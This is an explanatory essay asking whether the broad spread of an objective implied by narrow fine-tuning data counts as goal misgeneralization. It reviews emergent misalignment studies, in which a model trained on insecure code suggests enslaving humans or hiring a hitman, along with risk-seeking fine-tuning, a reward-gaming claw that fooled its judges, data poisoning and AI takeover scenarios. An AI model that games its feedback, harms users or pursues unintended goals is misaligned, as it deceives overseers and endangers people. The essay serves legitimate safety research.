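# Does the broad adoption of an objective implied by fine-tuning data count as goal misgeneralization?

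## The question and two experiments that raise it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Each example pairs a request x with the reply y that the developer would like to see, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that reply more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning does this by lowering the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples. The formula has no term for requests outside the set. How the model will answer those requests depends on how the weight changes affect its other replies, which developers mostly learn by testing.

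Fine-tuning data are narrow when all the examples belong to one task or subject, such as coding requests or questions about car repair. Narrow examples can still have more in common than their subject. For example, in a few hundred sales conversations, the assistant might always steer the customer towards the most expensive product. No reply contains an instruction to maximize revenue, but that aim would explain them all. An implicit objective is an aim or disposition that would explain the examples, although none of them states it. A "disposition" here is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, whether or not the model represents it as a goal. Several implicit objectives will often fit the same data. If the most expensive product is also the first in the catalogue, a rule of recommending the first item explains the conversations just as well.

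Broad adoption occurs when the fine-tuned model shows the implicit objective in situations unlike the training task. The sales model would be an example if it began recommending the most expensive treatment to people who asked about back pain.

This kind of spread can be useful. Developers fine-tune on a few thousand examples because they hope the model will apply the lesson to requests the examples don't cover, and it often does. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on true statements makes a model more accurate on new questions. Spread becomes a problem when the model picks up something the developer never asked for. AI safety researchers have a term that seems to fit this problem, goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a failure in which a system trained on a correct specification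 competently pursues an undesired goal in new situations. Two experiments from early 2025 show why the broad adoption of an implicit objective isn't obviously a case of this.

### Insecure code

The better-known of the two experiments appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with some code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability. The reply is only code, with no comment or warning, and the researchers removed every mention of security from the requests. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The assistant's function copies the file but also gives every user of the machine permission to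 change the copy.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests held back from training, while the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers also gave both models eight open-ended prompts unrelated to code, including what they would do as ruler of the world and what a user who has had enough of her husband should do. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones of a kind its developers had trained it to avoid, about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that the user hire a hitman.

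Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The first item on its list was robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

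The 20% is a rate over questions that the researchers selected, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet such an answer. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were not misaligned. The rate was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. It rose when the researchers required answers formatted as code, which made the test more like the training data. So the adoption covered a broad range of subjects, but it was uneven in strength and stronger when the test resembled the training task.

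At least three implicit objectives fit all 6,000 examples: "write insecure code when someone asks for code", "harm the user and don't mention it", and "behave as a malicious assistant would". They imply the same behavior for every coding request in the set but different behavior in the case of the husband. The study's control experiments, which varied the context around the same code, provide some evidence about which objective the examples support best.

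### Choices between a gamble and a sure thing

The other experiment is milder and may be more useful for this question, because nothing in its data is harmful. It comes from *Tell me about yourself*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a follow-up study posted on the Alignment Forum, describes the design. The training set has 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option, and the risky one is sometimes A and sometimes B. In one question, the model chooses between posting meme A, which will certainly get 100 likes, and meme B, which will get either 1,000 or none. The model must answer with a single letter. One version of the model is trained on answers that always pick the risky option, and another on answers that always pick the safe one.

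The examples don't include a description of what the options have in common. No label marks which option is the risky one, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. No example prompts the model to describe itself either, yet the fine-tuned model can do so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one exchange from the original work, in which the researchers asked the model about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and it answered "Risk-seeking".

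Other groups have since repeated the experiment. The study on the Alignment Forum used Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google. After training on four fifths of the questions, the model made the kind of choice it was trained to make about 97% of the time on the remaining fifth. Its answers to ten questions about its own attitude to risk also tended to match its training. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained another Gemma model on risky choices, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. They classed all its test answers as accurate self-descriptions.

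Self-description is one rather special new situation, but the disposition may extend to others. In an informal re-run on GPT-4o, Cocola (2025) asked the fine-tuned models which career, kind of media and weekend activity appealed to them most. The risk-trained model was more likely than the original model to choose the fast-paced, high-stakes job and "alternative conspiracy media", although no training question had mentioned conspiracy theories. When he trained a model on bare lotteries, with only probabilities and payoffs, the shift was weaker and the self-descriptions were noisier. This is one person's test on a few questions, but the contrast is suggestive. The original training questions are narrow in form but cover quite varied subjects, including memes, investments and the exploration of galaxies. A tendency that appears across all those subjects looks more like a character trait than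 one that appears only in choices about sums of money.

A more systematic study had a similar result. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fine-tuned several open models on money lotteries, with answers generated from a chosen attitude to risk, and then gave them a standard questionnaire about risk-taking in five areas of life. The most risk-seeking model scored highest on financial risk, but the differences between models were much smaller in health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Training on lotteries therefore seems to increase financial risk-taking more readily than other kinds.

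Most of this evidence also comes from asking models about their preferences, as the questionnaire, the weekend question and the 0-to-100 rating do. Stated preferences can change while behavior stays the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Instead of fine-tuning the models, they steered them by adding a direction to their internal activity while they ran, then measured their answers to questionnaires and their play in two gambling games. Directions built from descriptions of personality, including descriptions of risk-taking people, changed the self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed the play every time but hardly affected the self-descriptions. Because steering is a different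 intervention from fine-tuning, the result doesn't show that the risk-trained GPT-4o changed only how it described itself. But it does mean that the answer "Risk-seeking" alone is weak evidence that the model will take risks outside the quiz.

### Three verdicts on the risk-choice model

One might draw any of three conclusions about a model that has broadly adopted an implicit objective. The first is that it misgeneralized its goal, meaning that the training was sound but the model learned an aim its designer did not want. The second is that it generalized correctly, because the examples do imply the disposition it learned, and any fault lies in the examples. The third is that it did neither, because the designer had set no standard for the new situation or because what spread isn't a goal. All three conclusions seem plausible for the risk-choice model.

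In a hypothetical case of misgeneralization, a developer uses the 288 questions to build an opponent for a betting game and wants bold play in that game and ordinary behaviour everywhere else. The developer considers every training answer correct. The finished model plays as intended, but when a user asks for help choosing a career, it promotes the high-stakes job. It has lost none of its competence. The training answers fitted "take the gamble in this game" and "favour risk" equally well, and the model learned the one the developer didn't want.

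Someone who read the 288 answers in the model's training data without knowing their purpose would probably say that whoever gave them likes risk. OpenAI suggests that developers predict the effects of fine-tuning in much the same way, by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work, which is that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text and later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, a model that calls itself risk-seeking has drawn the natural conclusion from its examples and made no error. The result also fits the aim of *Tell me about yourself*, which was to make the model risk-seeking and find out whether it could say so.

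This reading is more convincing for the model's self-description, which follows closely from its choices, than for its preference for conspiracy media, since plenty of people who enjoy a bet read an ordinary newspaper. Even the word "risk-seeking" goes a little beyond the data. If the odds are even (the sample questions don't state them), the risky meme brings an average of 500 likes against a certain 100, and a similar question about investments offers an average of $75 against a certain $50. A model that always chose the higher average would give the same answers to both. In the galaxy question, which offers either 200 stars or none against a certain 100, the averages are equal at even odds, so the gamble has no such advantage.

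The case for "neither" starts with the possibility that the model may not have acquired an objective at all. When the study on the Alignment Forum removed the word "you" from its self-description questions, so that they no longer asked about the model, the answers changed little. Fine-tuning may therefore have produced a general tendency to favour risk-related words and options, which appears as a self-description when the question is about the model. Such a tendency can affect many answers without the model pursuing anything. The model also can't have got its weekend plans wrong unless someone had decided what they should be, and it's doubtful that anyone had done so in the actual experiment, as opposed to the story about the betting game.

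The facts about the model are nearly the same in all three readings. The readings differ over what the designer wanted, what the examples support, and what kind of thing the model acquired, and anyone who skips one of these questions tends to assume an answer to it. A workable order starts with the designer's intention, because "misgeneralized" means nothing until someone has said what the model should do outside the task. The second step is to set that purpose aside and ask which dispositions the examples imply, and how strongly. The third is to consider the learner, because the examples can't be the whole explanation if a different model or training method would have stopped at the narrow rule. The last step before a verdict is to ask whether the thing that spread is a goal, which takes evidence about behaviour as well as self-description.

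## What the published definitions of goal misgeneralization require

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed the term goal misgeneralization, and two groups published definitions of it in 2022. Researchers who use the term still cite both papers. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on human override of AI systems, is a recent example. Both definitions predate the experiments on insecure code and risky choices, and most of the cases behind them involve game-playing programs. They must be adapted somewhat to fit a fine-tuned language model, and some of the difficulty in judging such models comes from the definitions.

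### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns reward. The paper's best-known example uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only source of reward.

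The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward R the intended objective. The reward R′ that the agent seems to maximize is its behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some R′ other than R. If it just gets stuck or dies, that is a capability failure and doesn't count.

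"Appears to optimize" is vague, so the definition replaces it with a calculation based on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper describes two ways to predict what a system will do. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that gives an output for each input. The other treats it as an agent that acts to achieve a goal. The device description is better for a falling stone, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The agent description is better for a neural network that plays Go well, because the device description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas a goal of winning is short to state and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

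To compare the two descriptions, Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities for a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

In the upper formula, the sum runs over all reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R produces this trajectory, and η_agt(R) is the weight given to R before anyone has seen the trajectory. The lower formula does the same for devices d, each of which is a fixed rule for choosing actions. The researchers call p_agt the agent mixture and p_dev the device mixture because each averages over many possible explanations.

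Under their formal definition, a trained system undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and if, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The same quantities can be used to find the most likely goal, since the probability of a goal R given the trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

They checked the calculation on a small grid, using rule-generated paths instead of a trained network. For a path that headed competently to the goal's old location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, where lower means more probable. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, the values were 72 and 69, so the device description was slightly better. A path that always found the real goal was attributed to an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as the path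 to the old location. Comparing the mixtures therefore separates competent behavior from incompetent behavior, but the reward condition is needed to tell a good goal from a bad one.

The authors concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

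Even in CoinRun, researchers needed a further experiment to identify the agent's goal. The coin in training was next to a wall, so "go to the wall" explained the agent's behavior as well as "go right" did. The researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The risk-choice model's behavior is similarly ambiguous, because the model could be favoring risk or choosing the option with the higher average payoff. More questions of the same kind might not show which.

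The failure was also quite easy to prevent. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in testing. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A little variety helped less in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

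### The yellow gem and the red line

In CoinRun, the agent clearly should have collected the coin, because the game is about collecting coins and the reward code works wherever the coin is. Another of the maze experiments is closer to the situation of someone fine-tuning a language model.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow the color or the shape but not both. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting the occasions when it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

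According to the caption of the figure that shows the experiment, this is goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The verdict depends on that condition, because the training reward was for a yellow line and doesn't settle whether the color or the line mattered. If the designer had wanted the agent to collect yellow things, the 89% would be a success rate, even though the agent, its training and its behavior would be exactly the same.

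The formal definition has the same gap. No one can call test reward low until someone decides how much reward a red line and a yellow gem earn. In CoinRun, the reward code already specified the reward for the new levels. With the line and the gem, the designer has to decide, and it is debatable whether "misgeneralization" is a fair word for a choice by the agent that nobody had ruled out.

Ordinary fine-tuning resembles the second maze more than CoinRun, because its formula doesn't cover requests outside the examples. Somebody has to define the "test reward" for a reply to the user who has had enough of her husband before it can be low or high. That's easy when the reply advises hiring a hitman, which almost any developer would score as bad, but it's much less clear how to score the risk-trained model's weekend plans.

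### A definition for any learning system

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They start from a learned function f_θ, which turns inputs into outputs and has parameters θ (in a neural network, the weights). Training selects θ using a scoring function s, which rates how well f_θ does on the training data. In reinforcement learning, s is based on the reward, and in ordinary fine-tuning, it's based on how probable the model makes the example replies. Misgeneralization can occur whenever two settings of θ both score well on the training data but lead to different behavior on new inputs.

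The researchers define two further terms to distinguish goal misgeneralization from misgeneralization in general. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be quickly tuned to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch, for example with a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. They call this definition provisional. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if, without further tuning, it does the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it.

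A model can therefore have several goals at once in this sense. Its training goals are those consistent with its behavior in training, and its test goals are those consistent with its behavior in the new setting. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal (the one given by s), but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. In the paper's summary of examples, the intended and misgeneralized goals are both training goals, but only the misgeneralized goal is a test goal.

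In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its capabilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, as one of their examples shows. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated skillfully but followed the new partner and was penalized repeatedly, which is goal misgeneralization.

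For choosing examples, Shah and colleagues use three informal tests:

- **Misgeneralization.** The model was trained to behave well in the training setting, and it behaves badly in the new one.
- **Robust capabilities.** The model visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible in the new setting.

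The last of these leaves room for disagreement about which goal to attribute. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse running towards a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be to get that piece, to get any cheese, or to stop being hungry.

### "What's 6?"

The example closest to language model fine-tuning uses arithmetic dialogues. Shah and colleagues put ten worked dialogues into the prompt of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and had it continue in the same way. They didn't change its weights. In each dialogue, a person asks the computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown letter and then gives the answer. All ten expressions have exactly two unknowns.

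The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked the right number of questions, although some of its arithmetic was wrong. With no unknowns, it asked a pointless question. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the person replied with 6, it answered 8. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, describes the model as always asking the user at least one question before it answers.

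The intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible, but "ask something, then compute" fits the ten dialogues equally well. The model evidently kept the relevant skill, since it gave the correct sum as soon as it had asked its question. It also did very well at the unintended task of asking before answering. The example therefore passes all three tests, if such a small habit counts as a goal.

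This case is unusually clear because the prompt opens with a short description of the computer system. In that description, the expressions have "zero or more" unknown variables, and the computer gives the value once all the variables are known. The ten examples were consistent with both goals, but the description ruled one out. Shah and colleagues could therefore call the redundant question a mistake without relying on an unstated intention. In the risk-choice experiment, by contrast, no training example includes a description of where the risk-taking should stop.

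### A case that the authors left undecided

Their other language model example is harder to classify. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a 2022 model, on human judgments of its answers to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting might be goal misgeneralization. Perhaps the fine-tuning data included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal of doing so only for harmless questions. But OpenAI had told the labelers who judged the answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If those labelers would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the model did what its training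 rewarded, and the case isn't goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed with each other, which would have made the reward for such answers noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization.

Later papers don't always mention this doubt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls the example speculative, but presents it as a conjectured case of goal misgeneralization "rather than reward misspecification" and doesn't mention the labelers' instructions.

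The answer about shoplifting reads the same on either explanation, but a record of how the labelers scored similar answers would help to tell which is right. The feedback is easier to check when a model is fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples, because the examples are the feedback and one can read them.

### Wrong feedback and incomplete feedback

The doubt about InstructGPT comes from the distinction between misspecification and underspecification, which is important for fine-tuned models. Training feedback is misspecified when the behavior it rates most highly isn't what the designer wanted. It is underspecified when it is correct for the situations it covers but fits several goals that would lead to different behavior in new ones. Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralization in this second category.

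Misspecification can lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behavior that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that human judges rewarded for grasping a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

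Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by scoring the bad behavior with the training reward. The score is high if the system is exploiting a faulty reward and low if it has misgeneralized its goal. The claw got good marks from its judges, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing for a coin it ran past.

To place these failures, Shah and colleagues use a set of three objectives from earlier work by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team:

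- **The ideal objective** is what the designer has in mind, whether or not anyone has managed to write it down.
- **The design objective** is what the designer actually uses to build the system. In the terms above, it's the scoring function s.
- **The revealed objective** is the one that best describes what the system does.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the ideal and the design objective, while goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the design and the revealed objective. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* uses nearly the same three levels as DeepMind. The terminology is less consistent, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats "under-specification" as a common cause of misspecification, whereas Shah and colleagues contrast the two. The 2025 paper also notes that one system can have both misspecification and goal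 misgeneralization, if its designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly.

A small example from the appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper shows how the distinction works in numbers. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by letting it see which ones she chooses. The assistant assumes that she scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by some weight. It looks for weights that would explain her choices. Her real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, as if she enjoyed paying more and flying at night. In one of the two training choices, Alice picks flight A:

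| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Flight A ranks first under either set of weights, and so does Alice's pick in the other training choice. The assistant has a perfect training score but will later book her the worst flight available. Her feedback was correct but incomplete, so this is goal misgeneralization.

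Suppose that Alice had really wanted the assistant to book the cheapest flight every time. Her choices contradict that wish, because she took a flight costing 7 when there was one for 4, and one costing 8 when there was one for 5. An assistant with the goal she intended would get both training examples wrong. No learner could be expected to infer that goal from these examples, so the failure would be misspecification.

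This suggests testing fine-tuning data by asking how a model with exactly the intended goal would have scored on the training examples. If it would have scored worse than a model with the unwanted disposition, the data imply something the designer didn't want, and the fault is misspecification. If it would have scored just as well, the data only permit the unwanted disposition, and goal misgeneralization is possible.

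Whether a model fine-tuned on the 6,000 insecure coding examples can show goal misgeneralization depends on what its developer wanted. If a company wanted a good coding assistant and used the examples without checking them, the data are misspecified, because a model that wrote secure code would have scored worse on them. But a company might instead want a model that writes flawed code on request, to produce exercises for security students, and behaves normally in every other conversation. A model with precisely that goal would have had an excellent training score, so if the fine-tuned model tells a user to hire a hitman, this is a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

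Both halves of this test need qualification. A model with the intended goal needn't have scored exactly as well as one with the unintended goal, because training rarely reaches the best possible score. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. Apples earned reward and shields never did, so training provided the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent still kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

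Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They suppose that a fraction α of training situations distinguish the true goal from a substitute (a "proxy goal") and that training may stop up to ε short of the best score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training can, but need not, end with such a system. In CoinRun, an α of 2% made this outcome much rarer. They assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations, but acknowledge that in practice it may be misspecified in exactly those situations.

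The other qualification, which is more awkward for fine-tuning, is that examples can fit the intended goal perfectly and still be much better evidence for a different one. The company with the security exercises may have no wrong examples in its data, yet 6,000 silent sabotages look a lot like the work of someone malicious. By the test above, this is underspecification, because the intended goal fits every example. That seems rather generous to the company, which could have explained in its training requests what the code was for. Shah and colleagues' scheme distinguishes correct feedback from incorrect feedback, but it has no category for correct feedback that is strong evidence for an unintended goal.

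At the other extreme, if we required strict implication, examples would hardly ever imply anything. Alice's two choices suggest that she hates stops, but weights of 1, 1 and 3 would also produce them, and a traveler with those weights likes stops and likes expensive night flights even more.

### A checklist, and where the definitions disagree

Taken together, the two papers give six conditions for calling a fine-tuned model's broad disposition goal misgeneralization:

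1. The model does well on the training task.
2. The training feedback is correct, so a model with the intended goal would also have done well, or nearly so.
3. At least one other goal fits the training data about as well and differs from the intended goal in the new situation.
4. The intended goal covers the new situation, and the model's behavior there falls short of it.
5. The model could do the intended thing in the new situation, with at most a little tuning.
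6. What it does there instead amounts to competent pursuit of some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition contains only the fourth and sixth of these conditions. They give the first three in the surrounding discussion, where they assume high training reward and explain that a proxy must match the intended objective in training and diverge from it later. Shah and colleagues deliberately added the fifth.

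Because of that addition, the same behavior can count as goal misgeneralization under one definition but not the other. Suppose a CoinRun agent had learned to see coins only at the end of a level and would need long retraining to notice them anywhere else. If the coin were moved, the agent would still run skillfully to the right and earn little reward, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be a capability failure, because the agent couldn't have pursued the coin. This difference probably matters less for large language models. For instance, fine-tuning on insecure code is unlikely to have destroyed GPT-4o's ability to give a decent answer about an unhappy marriage.

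A disagreement about the sixth condition is more likely to affect these cases. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task that the model does almost as well as possible, and they accept "ask a question, then compute" as one. Langosco and colleagues require that a goal explain the behavior better than a simple rule does. "Before answering, ask for the value of something" is a very simple rule, so Gopher may be like the thermostat, whose behavior a goal and a simple rule explain about equally well. With a slightly different choice of priors, Gopher's question "What's 6?" would be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition but a quirk of a device under Langosco and colleagues'. The same doubt applies to a model that always picks the gamble.

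## Whose intention sets the standard

A verdict of goal misgeneralization compares what a model does with what its designer intended. Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal simply as the one "given by scoring function s". That takes five things for granted:

- There is one designer.
- The designer has an intention.
- The intention covers the situations where people test the model.
- The designer had it before seeing the results.
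- The scoring function expresses it correctly.

When all five hold, they are easy to overlook. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent is clumsy, so any improvement in its chopping brings more reward. Then it gets good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and it earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop less. We can tell from the low reward that clearing the trees was a mistake, without asking the researchers what they intended, because the game still gives reward in the new situation.

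A fine-tuned language model usually gets no such running score, and in practice any of the five assumptions can fail.

### Where the assumptions fail

Many companies fine-tune through a service, where the customer uploads examples and the model's developer trains a copy of the model on them. The resulting model has two designers. The developer has already trained it to behave in a certain way on nearly every subject, and the customer wants to change how it handles one task. When the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code answered a question about marriage by suggesting a hitman, it contradicted nothing in its 6,000 examples, none of which concerned marriage. It did contradict OpenAI's earlier training, so the standard for that answer came from OpenAI and not from the fine-tuning data.

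The developer and the customer who fine-tunes the model will usually agree, since a customer who pays to change one behavior presumably wants the others left alone. But if a game studio wants a villain who stays cruel in every conversation, it would welcome cruelty that spread beyond the training scenes, while the developer might not. We can't say whether that model has misgeneralized without specifying whose intention is the standard.

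In data poisoning, a more extreme case, someone slips examples into another person's training data to change the resulting model. The fine-tuning formula averages over all the examples, whoever wrote them, so the scoring function reflects two people's opposing aims. The owner of the data would call the poisoned examples wrong feedback, but they are correct by the poisoner's standard.

Researchers who build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a flaw, have an intention, but it may not be the kind needed to judge whether the result counts as goal misgeneralization. Some want a broad flaw, perhaps to test whether their colleagues can detect it, and are disappointed if it stays narrow. Others just want to find out whether the flaw will spread. They may predict the result, but that doesn't mean they intend it.

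A developer may also have given no thought to how the model should behave outside the task. This is probably the most common case, since fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to think about it. A developer can prepare the data, train the model and test it on similar requests without ever considering what it should tell someone with a bad back.

Such a developer will often have an opinion after seeing the model's answer, but that opinion may not show what they intended beforehand. If the model recommends a hitman, we can believe the developer who says "I never wanted that". It's harder to judge the same claim about the risk-trained model's weekend plans, because the developer might have liked them on another day. Conversely, a company might find an unplanned behavior profitable and decide that it had intended it all along.

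Even when there is one designer with a clear and early intention, the scoring function may not capture it. For example, a customer who wants normal behavior in medical conversations can't express this through a fine-tuning file that contains no medical conversations.

### The same model under four designers

In four hypothetical cases, the sales model discussed earlier has begun recommending the most expensive treatment to people who ask about back pain. The file, the model and the answer are the same in all four cases, and only the person who made the file is different.

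| Who made the file | What they wanted | Do the examples fit that aim? | Did they want the back-pain answer? | Verdict by their standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer using a fine-tuning service | Expensive recommendations in its shop and ordinary advice elsewhere | Yes | No | Goal misgeneralization, if the other conditions hold |
| A poisoner who passes the file to a retailer | Expensive recommendations everywhere | Yes | Yes | Correct generalization |
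| A researcher building a model organism | A sales habit that spreads to other subjects | Yes | Yes | Correct generalization |
| A developer who thought only about the shop | Expensive recommendations in the shop, with nothing decided about other subjects | Yes | Undecided | None |

"Correct generalization" here means only that the model did what the person whose intention sets the standard wanted. The poisoner and the researcher therefore get the same verdict, although the poisoner is cheating the public and the researcher presumably keeps the model in a laboratory.

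The poisoner's case can also be judged by the intention of the retailer who received the file. Suppose the retailer wanted each customer to get the product that suited them best. A model with that aim would have scored badly on every conversation where a cheaper product was the better choice, so the training data were misspecified by the retailer's standard. It is therefore correct to say both that the model generalized as the poisoner intended and that its training data were misspecified for the retailer.

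The difference between the retailer in the top row and the developer in the bottom row is even smaller. They wanted the same thing in the shop, and the developer would probably have agreed with the retailer about back pain after a minute's thought. It seems odd that whether the model has misgeneralized should depend on a minute's thought that had no effect on the model.

### The argument over the word

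Part of the oddness may come from the word "misgeneralization". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objected to it in a 2023 post called *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He describes two AIs that tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles during training, so both seem to be trying to make people happy.

One of these AIs cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks every human in a separate guarded cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other AI had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, but making people happy was never one of them. Its goals happened to balance in a way that made it act kindly in training. With more power, it loses that balance and uses most of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

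Soares thinks the two AIs would need different remedies. Developers would have to make the opiate AI's concept match their own even in extreme cases, but they would have to get the mixed-goals AI to care about one particular concept in the first place. He complains that Ngo and colleagues' paper on the alignment problem uses "goal misgeneralization" for both. He considers the term misleading for both AIs, but more so for the mixed-goals AI. He compares that AI to primates that evolved under selection for reproductive fitness and later invented condoms. They didn't extend a concept of fitness wrongly, because they hadn't been pursuing fitness.

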